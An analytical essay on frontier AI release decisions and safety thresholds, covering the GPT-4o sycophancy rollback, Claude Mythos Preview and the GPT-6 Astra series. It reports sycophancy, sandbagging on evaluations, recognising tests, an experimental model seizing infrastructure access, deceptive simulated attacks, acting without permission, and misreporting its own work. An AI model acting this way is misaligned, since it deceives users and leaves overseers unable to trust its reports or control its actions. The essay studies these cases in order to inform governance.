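OpenAI has a separate policy for its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that this policy applies above certain amounts of training computation. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on such thresholds.

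Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, and the company now publishes regular risk reports. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether an alarming test result stops development could therefore depend on how far ahead Anthropic is.

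Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Google also sets lower alert levels so that it can examine a model more closely before the model reaches a critical one. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google has to write a safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get it approved by an internal governance body.

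The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

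All these thresholds concern severe harm, so a model that flatters its users or misreports its own work may never reach one. Companies must handle such faults another way.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI described the decision a week later in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The model had done well in automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

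No capability threshold applied to the update, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. The testers were uneasy, but OpenAI had only their opinion to weigh against several good test results, and it launched the update. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users complained, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the test measured whether users liked the model. In training, OpenAI had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. If the model had learned to please people, that fault would improve its results on the test.

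OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public after its tests showed that the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Anthropic gave access only to approved organisations so they could use it to find and repair such flaws.

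The rule behind this decision is harder to identify, because Anthropic's thresholds cover weapons and AI research but not cyberattacks. Its policy probably did not require the restriction, and the company seems to have decided this case on its own merits. That speaks well of its caution, since it gave up sales it could have defended under its own rules. But it also left customers and rivals without a published standard for predicting when a model with these abilities would go on general sale.

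In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. The restriction on Mythos Preview had been a delay during which Anthropic built safeguards and its partners could repair their software. ITPro also mentions OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold an early GPT model as too dangerous. That decision was also temporary, and OpenAI published the full model later that year.

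### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy does have a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

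On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

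OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models write attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

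On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. The first condition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI's account describes two, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two are not many, but it took the stricter reading, although that meant more work and a later release.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were sufficient against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so protection against misuse depended heavily on the classifiers and account checks around the model.

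To assess the risk of unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied partly on its test modelled on the July attack on Hugging Face. Astra never exceeded its authorisation in that test, though Sol often had. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had just forbidden an action.

An experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and staff didn't notice at once, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could underperform in evaluations without getting caught when testers told it to. OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's better results in tests of ordinary conduct.

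OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got it that day and most other paying customers were to get it later, while people on the free tier or the cheapest plan got no access. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. This restriction mattered more than the staged release, because a head start of a few days leaves little time to discover a problem before the other customers get access.

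Sam Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. Twenty-five days after the release, AISI published its finding that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, for example by inventing identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to register that it was in a simulation, which might make the attacks less serious, but AISI's Robert Kirk said it also attacked targets it had described as real.

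AISI's result shows the risk of relying on a test modelled on one past incident, since a model can learn to avoid that kind of misconduct and still commit another. The result doesn't prove that the release was a mistake.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying reliably within its authorised scope and communicating properly with users about the work it had done.

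According to Mint, which relays the Journal's account, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, and it used external tools when that was unsafe. It also failed to state accurately what it had and had not done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that OpenAI had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor.

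These results came from OpenAI's internal alignment tests, but the press accounts don't name the tests or give failure rates. Jain did not cite a capability threshold, and a threshold would not have explained the decision, because OpenAI was already selling a model at the Critical level. The nearest written rule is OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception and similar faults as reasons to block a launch.

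Jain described the failure as one side of a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, or less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Suppose the appliance shop's assistant has to pay a refund and the payment service rejects its login. A lazy assistant stops and leaves the customer waiting, while a persistent one looks for another way and may use a manager's password if it finds one in an old email. Training that rewards finished tasks could easily encourage both persistence and overstepping, though OpenAI hasn't published evidence that it did so here.

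OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but put a smaller model in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol, on sale and said it would build later versions on the same base model as Astra. According to ITPro, it did not say whether it would keep testing Astra internally. That matters because most of the serious incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests, before any customer had the model.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI described it as its "first externally released model" to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. Like GPT-6 Astra, the model was also at Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological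 and chemical weapons.

OpenAI based this finding on five tests, which Mowshowitz lists. In one, the model has to work out from code and logs why OpenAI experiments failed. In the other four, it has to write faster code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing model on a fixed budget, and compete with known solutions to machine-learning problems. Its score for shortening training rose greatly. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests are too few to give a full picture, but sufficient together with the staff's experience of using the model.

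Under the framework, OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were adequate. It considered two main dangers. A model working as a researcher could corrupt research that later safety decisions depend on, for instance by altering test results or misreporting experiments to researchers. It could also obtain passwords or copies of models and run without permission. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and contained models more tightly during internal training and testing. Mowshowitz doubts that these measures would be enough in the situations that matter most.

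The first of these dangers is related to the model's tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This is a nuisance in a shopping assistant, but it is a mild form of what OpenAI is worried about when the model reports on safety experiments.

Outside testers found a separate problem in time for OpenAI to fix it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. An early variant without the surrounding classifiers had rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, unlike earlier models also tested without classifiers. By 6 November, OpenAI had supplied new variants for testing, and the updated version refused every such request. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the release.

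The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the repair restored a second layer of protection. The repair shows only that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had measured. Even so, few published cases link an outside finding so clearly to a change before release.

### Why one was shelved and the other released

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
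| Staying within its authorised scope | Below OpenAI's standard | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly in agentic work |
| Reporting its own work | Below OpenAI's standard, and more deceptive than its predecessor | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
| Decision | Shelved in September 2026 | Released in November 2026 with more monitoring |

OpenAI seems to have largely solved the first problem, or at least brought it back to the level seen in a model it had already released. The second problem remained to some extent. Both models' reports on their work were less honest than GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI shelved one model and released the other.

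The simplest explanation, which fits the published facts well, is that GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse. It misstated what it had done, which is more serious than leaving out an obstacle. It also exceeded its authority and then concealed it, and an agent that does both is far more dangerous than one that stays within bounds but writes incomplete reports.

But the facts would also fit OpenAI having applied a lower standard in November than in September. OpenAI has compared GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra but not with each other, and it hasn't said what rate of misreporting it would accept. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its scores may be too good. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests in the GPT-6.2 card.

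The day after the release, OpenAI described its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. It says its advisory group and board committee "may" take part in these decisions, so outsiders can't tell from this wording whether they did so for either model.

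### Commercial pressure

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but objects that a private company made it. A developer earns more if it has the best model on the market. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI had to hold its annual developer conference the next day without the new model. Jackson expects companies that are behind, such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, to feel even more pressure to release quickly.

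OpenAI follows its rivals closely. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost, and that its basic prices are 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 had come out eight days earlier. SecureBio was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before Fable 5.2 appeared, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI rushed. Competition could still have influenced the final release date, or how large a fault OpenAI considered tolerable.

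Developers respond that they have held back when it cost them money. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the company must be willing "to slow down or withhold further scaling" when it isn't confident enough about safety. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company's new controls also increased the computing overhead of development by about 20%.

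Some people suspect that a company shelves a model for publicity, to suggest that its technology is enormously powerful. Jackson replies that many people who work on AI sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors have reacted badly to news about those dangers. The stated reasons also make poor advertising, since customers are unlikely to be impressed by an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

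The cases support the critics on one point, which is that a capability threshold did not prevent a release in any of the five. OpenAI released both models that it had placed at a new level, with additional safeguards. The decisions to withdraw the GPT-4o update, restrict Mythos Preview and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were all judgements that didn't need a threshold. Thresholds did have effects, since OpenAI would probably have spent fewer weeks securing Astra without one. But whether a model goes on sale depends on how the company that profits from the sale interprets words such as "sufficiently".

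The judgements were not necessarily bad. OpenAI had the most room for interpretation when it declared Astra Critical and when it shelved Astra's successor, and both times it chose the more expensive course. The GPT-4o case is the clearest example of commercial influence, which acted through the evidence OpenAI relied on. OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign of quality, and the faulty model was good at winning approval. A sincere wish to release only safe models would not have prevented that mistake.

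The critics' strongest argument is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to decide the same way next time, and both have already changed their rules. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which ones are safe enough. CBS News reports that others, including the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, think the companies should manage the risks themselves. A public authority would have no product of its own to sell, but government review isn't necessarily stricter or better informed. The White House asked for no changes to Astra's safety measures before AISI published its findings, and in June the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market over a flaw whose seriousness was still in dispute.

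### Decisions that stay inside the company

All five cases are known because a company disclosed them or a reporter found out. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned launch date, and a newspaper was investigating the model. If a model fails its tests before anyone outside the company has heard of it, the company can drop it without announcing it, so there have probably been other cases that never became public.

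Some of the warnings that managers overrule stay private. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o became public because millions of people saw the model's flattery and OpenAI had to explain it. If managers dismissed similar doubts about a model that only OpenAI's staff use, there would be no customers to complain.

Outsiders cannot calculate how often a bad finding stops a release. They would need a list of every model that reached final testing, with the objections testers raised and the decision in each case. OpenAI's reviews should produce much of this information, but the public gets a system card only for models that are released.
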